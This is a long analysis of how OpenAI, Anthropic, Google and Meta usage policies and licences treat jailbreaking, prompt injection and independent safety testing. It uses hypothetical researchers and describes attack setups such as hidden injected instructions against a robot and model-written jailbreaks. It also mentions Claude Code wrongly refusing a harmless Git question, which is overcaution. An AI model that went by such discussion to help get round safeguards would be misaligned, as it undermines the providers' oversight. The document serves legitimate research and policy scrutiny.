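OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), which is mainly about violence, lists attempts to circumvent safeguards among the prohibited uses, alongside terrorism and weapons development. It also says that trained staff review flagged conversations in context, because automated systems may not fully capture "intent or nuance". This should help a researcher whose prompts look alarming individually but are obviously an experiment when read together. However, the policy has no exception for experiments, so a reviewer who understood exactly what she was doing could still correctly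 conclude that she had broken the rules.

### The November 2026 revision

OpenAI announced the current version on 21 October 2026, and *We’re updating our Usage Policies* (2026) told users the old one would apply until 20 November. *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists changes on training other models, protections for young people and high-stakes uses, national security and law enforcement, and businesses that resell access to OpenAI's models. It doesn't mention safety testing or circumvention, and the wording of the two bans is unchanged.

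OpenAI probably kept the two bans deliberately, since it edited the rules around them and elsewhere in the document. In the list under "Protect people", it rewrote the item just before them, on professional advice, and extended the item just after them, on national security, to law enforcement. Elsewhere it reworded a rule on automating "high-stakes decisions" to cover "high-stakes actions", and explained what those include.

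#### Exceptions for approved partners

The new version has a clause headed "OpenAI-approved use", in which OpenAI recognises that some prohibited uses are "beneficial to society provided there are appropriate safeguards". Independent safety testing fits that description well, but OpenAI reserves its exceptions for "specific partners".

OpenAI says it may make exceptions to "certain restrictions" without saying which, so it is unclear whether a partner could get permission to circumvent safeguards. The clause doesn't cover how to apply, how long a decision takes or whether OpenAI will give reasons for refusing. An established laboratory with contacts at the company can at least ask for an exception, but a student would struggle to present herself as a partner.

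Any exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions, and OpenAI may require written terms. This suits customers who know in advance exactly what they want to do, but it is less suitable for red-teaming. A tester who finds an unexpected weakness usually wants to follow it up, but would have to stop and ask again if it lay outside the approved use.

OpenAI has in effect restored a more formal version of the first of the two 2024 exceptions, which covered work it supports, but not the second, which didn't require its support.

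#### Does the sentence on research help?

The sentence on research and evaluation looks more promising. It allows "research, software development, model evaluation and benchmarking, and product development, within these boundaries". It follows restrictions on using OpenAI's outputs to train competing models and on extracting a model's protected reasoning.

A researcher could argue that safety testing is a kind of model evaluation, which OpenAI expressly permits. On her reading, the only limit is "these boundaries", which most naturally refers to the restrictions in the same section, and she stays within them because she isn't training a competing model or extracting protected reasoning. She could add that the permission is a year newer than the ban on unsolicited safety testing, so OpenAI must have known about the ban when it wrote the permission.

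This reading of "these boundaries" is correct, but the conclusion drawn from it is wrong, because OpenAI requires users to comply with the whole policy. A use that the training section allows can still break a rule in another section. For example, the same sentence permits software development, but that doesn't mean users may develop malware as long as they don't train a competing model with it. The permission to evaluate models must be limited in the same way.

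The sentence also has an obvious purpose unrelated to jailbreaks, which is to reassure ordinary customers. The restrictions on training are broad enough that a company comparing three models before buying one might wonder whether that is still allowed. OpenAI allows it, provided the company doesn't later use the outputs to train a competing model.

Still, the sentence is of some use to testers. Most evaluations are unsolicited and many include a few questions about safety, but the sentence makes it harder for OpenAI to treat them all as unsolicited safety testing. The paediatrician with her 50 questions can point out that it permits "model evaluation". OpenAI could reply that hers is the wrong kind of evaluation, but that would be awkward because it hasn't defined the kind it bans. Courts often read unclear wording in a standard contract against the company that wrote it. But OpenAI can suspend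 her account long before a court considers the wording, so in practice the sentence is more useful in an appeal to the company.

The sentence doesn't weaken the separate ban on "circumventing our safeguards", which applies whether or not anyone asked for the test. The doctoral student would have an arguable case for asking the model her 200 questions in plain words, but her 2,000 adversarial prompts would still break the usage policy. They would also break the consumer terms, which separately ban bypassing safety mitigations, so restoring the 2024 exception in the usage policy alone would not permit her study.

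## How has Anthropic's wording changed?

When researchers published their letter in March 2024, Anthropic's usage policy did not mention jailbreaking. Anthropic announced a new version two months later and, since 6 June 2024, has banned jailbreaking and prompt injection by anyone it hasn't approved. The current version, in force since 12 November 2026, bans some forms of circumvention that the 2024 rule did not cover. Researchers can still get permission in principle, but Anthropic doesn't explain in the policy how to ask for it.

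| In force from | Getting around Claude's safeguards | Permission | Using Claude for security research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2023 | No specific rule, but a ban on interfering with Anthropic's products | No exception, though users could email questions about what was allowed | No exception |
| 6 June 2024 | Ban on bypassing restrictions to get harmful output | A use case that Anthropic has approved | No exception |
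| 15 September 2025 | Probably a ban close to the 2024 or the current one | Probably Anthropic's approval | Supported if the system's owner consents |
| 12 November 2026 | Ban on bypassing or interfering with any guardrail | Prior authorisation from Anthropic | Allowed on the user's own systems, with the owner's authorisation, or within a bug bounty or disclosure policy |

### The policy at the time of the letter

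Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) took effect on 15 September 2023, and the consumer terms in force from February 2024 required Claude's users to follow it. Under the item closest to a rule on jailbreaking, users could not "interfere with or negatively impact" Anthropic's products. That could cover a jailbreak, but it more naturally describes overloading the service or disrupting it for other people, because a jailbreak usually changes only the answers in the tester's own conversation.

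The rules on content were a bigger obstacle. Anthropic banned using Claude "in connection with, including to generate" the material on its list, so a tester could break the policy just by obtaining and recording the output. The list included erotica and instructions for any type of crime, and it had no exception for research. It also had gaps, since a jailbroken Claude's recommendation of a dangerous dose of medicine for a child would not clearly have matched any item.

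Anthropic could respond to a violation by warning the user, suspending them or adjusting the safety settings on their account. After an adjustment, a researcher might be testing a stricter version of Claude than other people were using. The policy ended with an email address for anyone unsure whether a particular use was allowed.

### The 2024 ban

Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (10 May 2024) outlined the "significant updates", which concerned elections, products for children, law enforcement, privacy and high-risk uses such as legal guidance. The announcement doesn't mention jailbreaking. The new rule on it is in the policy itself, under the heading "Do Not Abuse our Platform".

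Anthropic told users not to intentionally bypass restrictions "for the purposes of instructing the model to produce harmful outputs". It gave jailbreaking and prompt injection as examples and made an exception for "an authorized use-case approved by Anthropic".

The clause clearly covered the doctoral student with her 2,000 adversarial prompts. It did not cover a novelist whose grim plot led Claude to write something it would normally refuse, because the novelist had not intentionally bypassed anything. It also did not cover a researcher who reworded a harmless question after Claude had wrongly refused it, because she wasn't trying to get harmful output.

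In the same revision, Anthropic deleted the item about interfering with its products, presumably because the new clause covered the same concern more precisely. It also deleted the invitation to email questions about what the policy allowed, keeping the address only for reports of inaccurate, biased or harmful output. The revised policy therefore allowed jailbreaking with approval but gave no address for requesting that approval.

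The 2024 version also prohibited using a different account to get around a ban. If Anthropic had banned Reid Southen, as Midjourney did three times, he would have broken this rule by returning to Claude under another account, even if the ban had been a mistake.

### Was this a new restriction?

Anthropic's June 2024 clause may have introduced a new restriction on researchers, since no earlier rule had named jailbreaking. But if the earlier, vaguer rules already prohibited it, the clause was instead the first written acknowledgement that someone could get permission.

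Some evidence supports the more generous reading. Longpre and colleagues reported in March 2024 that Anthropic had already suspended accounts during public interest research, so the lack of a specific rule had not protected every researcher. The 2023 policy's content rules also covered many successful jailbreaks. For example, a tester who got Claude to explain how to commit a burglary had broken those rules regardless of the method. But Longpre and colleagues withheld the details of the suspensions, which may have had nothing to do with jailbreaking.

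The doctoral student's experiment shows why the first reading is still better. In 2023, whether her 140 harmful answers violated the policy would have depended on their subject. Instructions for a crime would have violated it, but dangerous medical advice probably would not have. From June 2024, the method she used to get all 140 was prohibited. Her 1,860 failed attempts are harder to classify, because Anthropic banned bypassing restrictions and did not mention attempts. She could reasonably argue that a failed jailbreak was allowed because it did not bypass anything, but she could not plan a study around that argument, since she would not know in advance which prompts would fail.

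The new route to permission also changed less than it might seem. Anthropic could always have waived its rules for someone it trusted, and the 2023 policy had told people where to write. The 2024 clause added an official statement that some jailbreaking could be legitimate. An approved tester could cite it if another part of the company threatened to close her account, but it did not help testers without approval.

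Nothing in the announcement suggests that the letter prompted the change. If it did, Anthropic adopted little of what the letter called for, since the company kept the power to decide who may test.

OpenAI's policy was more permissive until the company deleted its research exception in 2025. Anthropic's clause now compares fairly well, since it allows for authorisation without limiting it to "specific partners".

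### How the current ban is wider

Anthropic has revised its usage policy twice since 2024. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) announces the version that took effect on 15 September 2025 and summarises changes to the rules on cyberattacks, AI agents, political content and law enforcement, but does not mention jailbreaking.

Anthropic announced the next revision on 8 October 2026, according to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü (*Yapay zekaya hakaret eden kullanıcı yasaklanacak*, 2026). ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* describes a copy archived on 21 October, which gives 12 November as its effective date.

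Anthropic currently forbids users to intentionally "bypass or interfere with capabilities, restrictions, or guardrails" in its products without prior authorisation. In 2024, the ban applied only to people who wanted harmful output. Instructing the model to produce such output is now one example of bypassing, alongside getting around the sign-up or log-in process. Anthropic must have made this change in September 2025 or November 2026.

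This matters most to researchers who study restrictions without seeking anything harmful. Suppose a researcher wants to measure how often Claude refuses reasonable questions about medicine, and rewords each refused question until she gets an answer. The 2024 clause did not apply to her, but the current one arguably does because she is deliberately getting past a restriction, even though the restriction was a mistake and the answers are harmless. Anthropic is unlikely to object.

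The word "prior" is also new. A researcher who finds a jailbreak and then reports it does not meet the condition, even if she acted carefully and reported it the same day. Longpre and colleagues had wanted companies to judge good faith afterwards, based on what the researcher did.

Reading the clause as a ban on asking dangerous questions in plain words goes too far, even though it lists "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs" as a way of bypassing guardrails. A plain question leaves the safeguard in place and able to work, while Anthropic's examples, jailbreaking and prompt injection, are ways of getting around it. The student could probably put most of her 200 questions to Claude without breaking this clause.

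Some plain questions break other rules, though. Anthropic's ban on promoting or facilitating self-harm includes "soliciting methods", and its ban on sexually explicit content covers requests as well as depictions. On these subjects, a tester's question can violate the policy even if Claude refuses to answer.

#### Blocks and suspicion

Anthropic has become more careful about what it infers from a blocked request. ConductAtlas' *Universal Usage Standards* summarises the earlier policy as allowing Anthropic to block or change Claude's responses when it judged that a user's inputs broke the rules. A block therefore implied that the user had done something wrong. A blog post from April 2026, *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, describes one such case. Its author asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, about new configuration options in Git,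 which programmers use to track changes to their code. The tool replied that the request appeared to violate the usage policy.

This is a single user's account, but it illustrates the problem that Anthropic addresses in the current version by stating that encountering a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". That sentence should help people who trigger a filter by accident. It offers less to someone who deliberately triggers the same filter hundreds of times, because repeated blocks are evidence of a pattern, and a jailbreak study may produce exactly that pattern.

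Anthropic has also lowered its threshold for penalties. In 2023 it said it might act if it discovered a violation, and in 2024 if it learned of one. It may now act if it suspects that a user "may have violated" the policy. Automated enforcement probably worked this way already, and Anthropic has restored warnings to its list of possible responses after leaving them out in 2024. But a tester whose case depends on a close reading of the word "bypass" could now be penalized on suspicion.

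### Who can use the exception for security research?

The current policy contains a clear exception for security research, but the exception does not lift the ban on bypassing Claude's guardrails. It appears at the end of a section on compromising computer systems and networks, and begins with the words "This section does not prohibit". The ban is in a different section, on abuse of Anthropic's platform.

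The exception covers using Claude to test other systems. The work must be legal, and it must be on "systems you own or operate", be authorised by the system's owner, or fall within an authorised bug bounty or vulnerability disclosure policy. When Anthropic introduced the section in 2025, it said it would continue to support people who look for vulnerabilities with the owner's consent, which suggests that it saw the permission as clarifying existing practice.

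Suppose a hospital hires a security consultant to look for flaws in its appointment system. She may ask Claude to help, because the hospital owns the system and has agreed to the test. If Claude refuses to write code she needs, she may not jailbreak it, because the hospital cannot waive Anthropic's rules on Claude. She can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program instead.

Even if Claude counts as a computer system, so that testing it is security research under the exception, a researcher would still need authorisation from Anthropic, as Claude's owner, or would have to stay within the scope of Anthropic's bug bounty. Either form of permission would probably also allow the testing under the ban on bypassing guardrails.

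Developers who build products on Claude are in a more confusing position. A shop that tells its Claude-based sales assistant not to offer discounts may want to test whether customers can persuade it to offer one anyway. Because the shop wrote that restriction, testing it arguably does not bypass one of Anthropic's. Testing whether users can trick the assistant into writing hate speech is different, because Claude's own safeguards are supposed to prevent that.

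The difficulty is greatest for developers who connect Claude to hardware. Anthropic tells them they should assess "possible risks such as prompt injection or manipulation". The obvious way to test whether hidden instructions could take control of a warehouse robot is to hide some and see what the robot does. Yet Anthropic lists prompt injection among the things users must not do without prior authorisation. Anthropic surely doesn't want developers to skip the test, so a sensible reading is that it tolerates attacks on a developer's own product, but it doesn't say so in the clause.

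#### Using Claude to test another company's model

Anthropic also forbids using Claude to "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services", under the heading of fraudulent and abusive practices. The 2024 policy had no such item. Researchers often use one model to generate or score large numbers of test prompts for another. If those prompts are jailbreaks aimed at ChatGPT, this item appears to cover them.

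The exception for security research doesn't apply here either, because it covers only the section on computer systems. The student could therefore break Anthropic's policy by asking Claude to write adversarial prompts for use elsewhere, even if she never used one on Claude. Read literally, the item has no exception even for a tester who has the other company's permission. Enforcing it against such a tester would be odd, since she would be getting around the company's guardrails but not its terms.

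### Could hostile testing count as cruelty?

Most press coverage of the November 2026 revision concerned a new ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Anthropic has said it is uncertain whether models such as Claude have any moral status, and as a precaution, in August 2025 it let two of them end persistently abusive conversations.

Adversarial testing can resemble this behaviour. A tester may keep up a long, hostile conversation to see whether Claude's safeguards weaken, and she is supposed to persist after it refuses. Her best defence in the policy is the word "needless", because hostility isn't needless if a test requires it to answer a research question.

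Anthropic said in its announcement that the rule against abusing Claude was for extreme cases "with no discernible purpose" and did not apply to "model testing and research", as quoted in Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*. Unusually, this exempts research without requiring approval first, but the exemption is in the announcement and not in the policy. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026) notes that the company has not published a comprehensive definition of abusive behaviour.

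A tester may have a real purpose that isn't discernible from a single conversation. A long, hostile exchange may look pointless to a reviewer who hasn't seen the other 199 in the experiment. The tester could explain the purpose at the start of each conversation, but that might spoil the result, because a model may answer differently if told it is being tested.

The likely consequences are mild. Anthropic said that Claude's ability to end conversations would remain the main way of enforcing the rule. Sözcü reports that a user can then start a new conversation or edit an earlier message and continue from there, and that Anthropic announced no separate system of account bans for abuse. Anthropic can still suspend accounts under its general powers. For most testers, the main problem would be deciding whether to count a conversation that Claude ended as a refusal or as missing data.

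The cruelty rule therefore poses little risk to researchers, and the exemption from it is correspondingly narrow. It lets testers be rude to Claude for research, but they still need authorisation to jailbreak it.

### How does a researcher ask for authorisation?

In its current usage policy, Anthropic provides no form or address for requesting authorisation, no criteria for granting it and no deadline for answering. It also doesn't say who decides or whether authorisation must be in writing. A researcher would want written authorisation if an automated system later flagged her account.

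Anthropic's help-centre page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), dated 16 March, covers only government customers. It lists five considerations, including the agency's legal authority, its safeguards against misuse and how much independent oversight it has. These give an intelligence agency a rough idea of how Anthropic will judge its request, but the page has no equivalent for a university laboratory that wants to test Claude's safeguards.

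Anthropic changed its usage policy after June 2024 to allow special terms for governments. Two archived copies carry the same effective date, but only one has the passage on government contracts, so Anthropic evidently changed the text without changing the date. The jailbreaking clause is identical in both copies. Anthropic edited the policy and wrote a help page to explain how governments could get an exception, but it did neither for researchers.

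Some researchers may not need a general procedure. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists working with outside experts on threat models, which describe how its systems might cause serious harm, as one way the company may assess risk. If that work involves attacking Claude's safeguards, the experts' arrangement with the company presumably authorises it. An invitation to hunt for jailbreaks under Anthropic's bug bounty should also authorise such attacks within the bounty's scope.

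Everyone else has to find their own way to ask for permission. The student's most obvious option is to write to the user safety address, although Anthropic now gives it for reporting bad output. She could borrow from the government criteria by describing her safeguards, her university's oversight and what she will do with the harmful answers. She should ask for permission that covers the content as well as the method, because permission to jailbreak Claude might not cover everything she wants to ask it. The words "without prior authorization" qualify the ban on bypassing guardrails, but not the separate bans on soliciting suicide methods or requesting sexual content.

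A researcher who emails Anthropic for prior authorisation and gets no reply still doesn't have it, just as if Anthropic had refused. Anthropic publishes no deadline for replying, so she also can't tell when to stop waiting.

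## How has Google's wording changed?

Google banned attempts to get around its safety filters in March 2023, a year before the researchers' letter and more than a year before Anthropic's policy mentioned jailbreaking. It has since added two exceptions. The broader one, in its usage policy, the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, covers science and several other purposes, but only when Google chooses to apply it. The other, in the Terms of Service for Gemini, Gmail and dozens of other products, covers only testing within Google's programmes. Both documents apply to anyone who jailbreaks the Gemini app, so a researcher outside those programmes breaks the rules even if her work is plainly scientific.

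### The first ban

Google's policy dated 14 March 2023 prohibited "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters" and intentionally driving a model to act against company policy. The second prohibition covers jailbreaks that overcome a model's trained refusals without bypassing a separate filter. Because attempts counted, the doctoral student's 1,860 failed prompts would have violated the policy, as would the 140 that worked.

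Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023), dated the same day, also barred users from trying to bypass safety features, and presented this as an existing rule. A January 2022 version of Google's general terms already prohibited "hacking or bypassing our systems or protective measures". That was ten months before ChatGPT came out, so Google presumably had conventional hacking in mind. In 2023 it applied the same rule to the safety features of its AI products.

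None of these bans had an exception for research. The policy made an allowance for a user's purpose only in its ban on sexually explicit content, which did not cover content created for scientific, educational, documentary or artistic purposes. A researcher who met that exception did not need Google to agree.

### The terms of May 2024

Google had announced new general terms by mid-April 2024, about six weeks after the letter, which took effect on 22 May. The new terms incorporated the separate generative AI terms, according to 9to5Google's *Google updates Terms of Service for 2024* (2024). In a new section on abuse, Google (2024) banned jailbreaking, "adversarial prompting" and prompt injection, "except as part of our safety and bug testing programs".

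Google revises these terms about every two years and was due to do so, so the timing alone doesn't show that it was responding to the letter. In a summary for European users, Google (2024) said it added the new section because "a small number of people have not been respecting our rules". The summary doesn't mention research or the exception for testing programmes.

Unlike Anthropic, Google already explicitly banned circumvention, so its new clause mainly gave testers in its programmes an exception they had not had before.

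Google doesn't define "adversarial prompting", so the term could widen the ban. In one common sense, a teacher is prompting Gemini adversarially if they add irrelevant sentences to a maths problem to see whether it gets confused. But Google presents everything on the list as an example of abusing, harming, interfering with or disrupting its services, and a trick question does none of those things. That argument would be harder to make for jailbreaking, which Google names as an example of abuse.

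Another item on the list bans "bypassing our systems or protective measures" and has no exception. Read literally, it would apply even to testers Google had invited. That would make the exception for testing programmes pointless, so the more specific item must take priority. Google also bans "providing services that encourage others to violate these terms". This could cover a website that collects working jailbreaks for Gemini and invites visitors to try them, but not a paper that describes a jailbreak, because a paper is not a service.

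Google updated its terms again on 30 July 2026. The version for Germany kept the jailbreaking clause word for word (Google, 2026). Neither Google's summary of the European changes (Google, 2026) nor its email to users, *Learn more about our updated Terms of Service* (2026), mentioned jailbreaking or research. The clause probably stayed the same in the versions for other countries too. ConductAtlas' *Acceptable Use and Prohibited Conduct* reproduces it from a copy captured three weeks before the update, and ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) lists new wording on network costs and professional advice but nothing on jailbreaking. A model wrote the change record and nobody checked it, so it is only supporting evidence.

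### The exceptions of December 2024

Google rewrote its usage policy on 17 December 2024. It moved the ban on circumvention under a heading about security, and the ban now covers generating or distributing content that facilitates "circumvention of abuse protections or safety filters". Google also removed the word "attempts" from the ban, but its help page still lists attempts among the things its systems look for, so the change makes little difference to someone whose jailbreak fails.

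The new heading covers the security of other companies' services as well as Google's, so the student would probably break the policy by asking Gemini to write jailbreaks for Claude. Anthropic's policy likewise appears to forbid asking Claude to write jailbreaks for Gemini.

In the same revision, Google added that it "may make exceptions" for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms. This applies to the whole policy, including the ban on circumvention. A good safety study could qualify on both scientific and public-benefit grounds. Google doesn't require advance approval, so it could grant an exception afterwards, perhaps on appeal. This makes its wording closer than Anthropic's to what Longpre and colleagues wanted, which was judgement after the fact.

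But Google does not promise to grant exceptions and gives no address for requesting them. The revision also removed the 2023 sentence that exempted scientific and educational content from the ban on sexually explicit material. Researchers who test whether Gemini will produce such material must now rely on Google making an exception, whereas before they could argue that the ban did not cover their work.

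Google's announcement, *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, described the exceptions as covering certain "educational, artistic, journalistic or academic use cases". Li observed in *Google simplifies Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the policy itself gives no detail beyond its one sentence on the exceptions.

It also states that the update neither introduced new policies nor changed how Google enforces them. A test that would have got an account restricted on 16 December would presumably have had the same result on 18 December. If Google was already making exceptions for researchers, the new sentence put that practice in writing, so people can cite it. The sentence did not commit Google to making exceptions if it wasn't already doing so.

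### Which document governs a jailbreak study?

A researcher could argue that the broad exception in the usage policy overrides the narrow one in the general terms. Google gives a service's additional terms priority over the general terms when they conflict, and the usage policy is more specific to AI.

This argument probably fails. Google seems to treat policies and additional terms separately, since it reserves the power to suspend people who breach "these terms, service-specific additional terms, or policies". Even if the usage policy counts as an additional term, it doesn't conflict with the general terms. Google says only that it may make exceptions "to these policies", and until it makes one, both documents forbid jailbreaking.

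The general terms therefore determine whether the student may send her 2,000 adversarial prompts to the Gemini app. They allow this only as part of one of Google's testing programmes, and how much that helps her depends on what the programmes accept. If Google expressly approved her study under the usage policy, it could hardly punish her under the general terms, but an approval that mentions both would be safer.

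The broad exception is more useful for her 200 plainly worded questions. Asking a dangerous question directly is not jailbreaking, so the clause in the general terms doesn't apply. The usage policy might apply, because it bans generating content such as instructions for making illegal substances. A scientific exception would be enough here, if Google were willing to make one.

A paediatrician who tests a model with 50 ordinary questions about medicine doses for children doesn't need an exception from Google's policy. Unlike OpenAI, Google doesn't ban "unsolicited safety testing", and she isn't trying to make the model break a rule. Google's wording is clearly better than OpenAI's for researchers who run ordinary safety tests.

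### Developers and cloud customers

Researchers often use Google's models through an API, which has its own terms. Google's rules also differ between models that run on its servers and models that people can download.

| Route to the model | Ban on circumvention | Exception that could cover a jailbreak study |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | In the general terms and the usage policy | Google's testing programmes under the general terms; Google's discretion under the usage policy |
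| Gemini API | In the API terms and the usage policy | Google's discretion, under the usage policy only |
| Google Cloud | In the usage policy | Google's discretion |
| Older Gemma models, downloaded | In a separate Gemma policy | None |
| Gemma 4, downloaded | None in the licence | None needed |

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), effective 23 March, forbids developers to "attempt to bypass" the safety features that block harmful content. The sentence has no exception for testing programmes. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), effective 2 May, contains the same sentence. Developers must also follow the usage policy, so the student would gain no extra permission by moving from the app to the API.

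She would gain some control over the filters, however. Google lets developers adjust some safety settings, and doing so is not bypassing the filters. In 2024 Google told developers to lower the settings only if necessary and appropriate. It now makes them responsible for choosing suitable settings, though it may still review applications with looser ones. A researcher measuring how often the model itself refuses plain questions can therefore turn down a filter that would otherwise hide the model's answers, but she still may not use adversarial prompts to defeat the refusals.

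The API terms are also less strict for developers who test their own products. They ban bypassing features that block harmful content, but they don't separately ban prompt injection. If a company connected Gemini to a warehouse robot, it could hide an instruction to move the wrong box and see whether the robot obeyed. Google's wording appears to permit this test because the company isn't trying to get harmful content, whereas Anthropic's rule names prompt injection and doesn't make clear whether a developer may run such a test. But Google's help page gives prompt injection as an example of getting around safety protections, so the test might still attract attention.

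Google is likely to see what developers are doing. On the paid service, it logs prompts and responses for a limited time to detect violations of its usage policy, a practice missing from the 2024 terms. On the free service, human reviewers may read prompts after Google has separated them from the user's account, and Google may use the content to develop its models. This could spoil a study, because a later version of Gemini trained on the student's 2,000 prompts may do better on her test without being safer in general. Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK get the paid service's data rules even when they pay nothing.

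Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services to organisations, applies the same usage policy alongside a general acceptable use policy. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* describes automated classifiers that look for violations of both. If the classifiers detect something suspicious, Google Cloud may log the customer's prompts to investigate. Customers must also stop their own users, and any third parties they give access to, from breaking the acceptable use policy. A laboratory that shares its cloud account with visiting researchers could therefore be held responsible for their experiments.

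Some unreleased products come with stricter conditions. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* allows customers to use a preview product only for "evaluation and testing purposes" and bars them from showing the output to a third party unless Google agrees in writing. A researcher could therefore test a product but be unable to publish any of its output. These restrictions matter less than they first appear to, because Google exempts a list of models on its main AI platform, including Gemini 3 Flash.

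### Models that people can download

Google's biggest concession to testers concerns Gemma, a family of models that people can run on their own computers. When Google launched Gemma in February 2024, it carried over its ban on circumventing safety filters into the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). The ban applied to the user's own copy, so a researcher could break the policy by jailbreaking a model on an offline laptop.

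That policy still covers the older models. Under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026), last modified on 1 April, anyone who passes on a copy must impose the same restrictions on the next user. If a user breaks the terms, Google can end the agreement, and the user must then delete every copy. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but it is hard to see how it could restrict a model running on an offline laptop.

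Gemma 4 came out the next day under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict what people use the software for. Google said in its announcement, *Gemma 4* (2026), that under this licence developers wouldn't need to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the documentation for the largest model in the family, encourages developers to add suitable safeguards but doesn't mention a prohibited use policy. The student could run all 2,000 of her prompts on this model at home without breaching a Google rule on circumvention.

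She would lose that freedom if she used the same model through Google's API. In *GEMMA API. Important question*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer called Dawid_M asked which rules apply to Gemma when it is used through the API. The reply, apparently from Google's staff, was that the API terms and the usage policy apply because Google hosts the model. This makes some sense, because Google is responsible for what its own servers produce and has little control over anyone else's. But it also means that Google bans some prompts on its servers that it allows when people run the same weights on their own computers.

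Google did not extend this approach to all its downloadable models. Its policy for the medical models, dated November 2024, still bans attempts to circumvent safety filters, and its only exception for science applies to sexual content. Hospitals may want to know how easily someone could get such a model to give dangerous advice, but an outsider who tests this can break the licence.

### What happens after a violation?

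Google says it will notify users in the product, by email or both when it confirms a violation of its usage policy. If repeated violations lead to a restriction, the notice includes a link for appeals. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues marked Google "no" both for explaining its enforcement and for hearing appeals about Gemini. Google's help page now provides for both, though it sets no deadline for a decision and doesn't mention an independent reviewer.

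The general terms give Google more discretion. Under the German version, Google may suspend or delete an account for a single material breach. It promises advance notice, reasons and a chance to fix the problem when reasonably possible, unless it has objective and concrete reasons to think that a warning would compromise the security of its services. Google classifies circumvention as a security matter, so it could try to use that exception against a jailbreaker. But it would still need some reason to think the warning itself would do damage, which is difficult to show when a researcher has already described her study openly.

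People who think Google has restricted their accounts in error can appeal. This suits someone whose innocent question triggered a filter. The student, however, would have to admit that she sent the prompts, then argue that her work deserved a scientific exception. She could quote the December 2024 wording, but Google could accept every fact in her appeal and still refuse it.

If Google banned her, she could lose much more than access to Gemini. Google's *List of services & service-specific additional terms* places Gmail, Drive, Docs, Photos, Scholar and Colab, a tool for running code in a web browser, under the same general terms. If she used one personal account for everything, she could lose her correspondence with co-authors, her draft paper and the code for her experiment, as well as the study plan and records she needed for her appeal.

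She could reduce the risk by keeping copies elsewhere and running the experiment from a separate account in her own name. The jailbreaks would still not be allowed, and the penalty might still extend to her other accounts, because Google reserves the right to end a person's "access to the services", which is not limited to the account she used for testing.

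## How do Meta's rules for downloadable and hosted models differ?

A researcher who runs one of Meta's Llama models on her own computer has no Meta account to lose, but she must still follow the model's licence. Since September 2024, the licence's use policy has banned circumventing safety measures, with no exception for research. In August 2026, Meta released a newer downloadable model, Muse Glimmer, under a licence without that ban. Meta's hosted models have stricter rules. Anyone who uses them through Meta's API generally needs an account and may circumvent a safeguard only with Meta's express permission.

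### How does a licence bind someone who has the weights?

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) applies to anyone who clicks "I Accept" or uses or distributes any part of the model. The use policy is part of the agreement, so a user who breaks the policy also breaches the licence. Meta may then end the agreement, in which case the user must delete the model. The licence doesn't require Meta to give a warning or offer an appeal. The licence in Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E*, which took effect on 5 April 2025, works the same way.

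Many people get Llama from someone other than Meta, so anyone who passes on a copy must include the licence. A researcher who clicked "I Accept" has agreed to a contract. Meta could accuse her of breaching it even if copyright does not cover model weights, a question Klyman considers unsettled. Someone who copied the weights from a colleague and never saw the licence has a better defence, because Meta would probably have to rely on copyright.

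Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says that Meta has no access to a downloaded model's inputs or outputs unless someone sends them to Meta or publishes them. Meta has more control over who gets the weights. To download Llama 4 from Meta's page on Hugging Face, people must give their full legal name, date of birth and organisation. Meta could presumably turn down a researcher who asked for its next model, though she might find a copy elsewhere.

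Some Llama users do have accounts that can be closed. The larger Llama 4 model, Maverick, has 400 billion parameters, and Meta says its larger models typically need several graphics processors. A student without that hardware may have to use a copy hosted by a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, which can add its own terms and close her account.

Meta does not license some of its downloadable models to researchers who live in the European Union. Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B*, which reproduces the licence and the use policy, denies people who live in the EU and companies based there the rights to Llama 3.2's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Llama 4's policy has the same restriction, and both Llama 4 models that Meta launched in April 2025 are multimodal. A doctoral student living in Paris therefore has no licence to run Llama 4 for her own study, whether or not she jailbreaks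 it. She may still use another organisation's product that contains the model.

### When did Meta ban circumvention?

The ban first appeared in a Llama policy about six months after the March 2024 letter.

| Model | Released | Rule on circumventing safeguards | Exception for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | None | None |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | None | None |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | None | None |
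| Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | Ban on intentionally circumventing or removing safety measures | None |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Same ban | None |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | None in the licence | None needed |

The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* covered Meta's main model when researchers published the letter. It listed harmful uses, such as planning violence or writing malware, but had no rule against getting around safeguards. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* and *Llama 3.1 Acceptable Use Policy* had no such rule either. Diffchecker's *llama 3.1 AUP*, a side-by-side comparison, shows that Meta changed only names and links between those two versions.

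The Llama 3.2 policy, released on 25 September 2024, introduced the ban. Users agree not to use the model, or let others use it, to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", and not to help anyone else do so. The same item forbids turning on features that Meta has switched off. The Llama 4 policy contains the same words, according to the copy in ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of software licences.

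Meta's policy for another model, Chameleon, has almost the same ban, without the word "intentionally". It has no exception for research either. Meta may have written the Chameleon version first, but that policy is undated.

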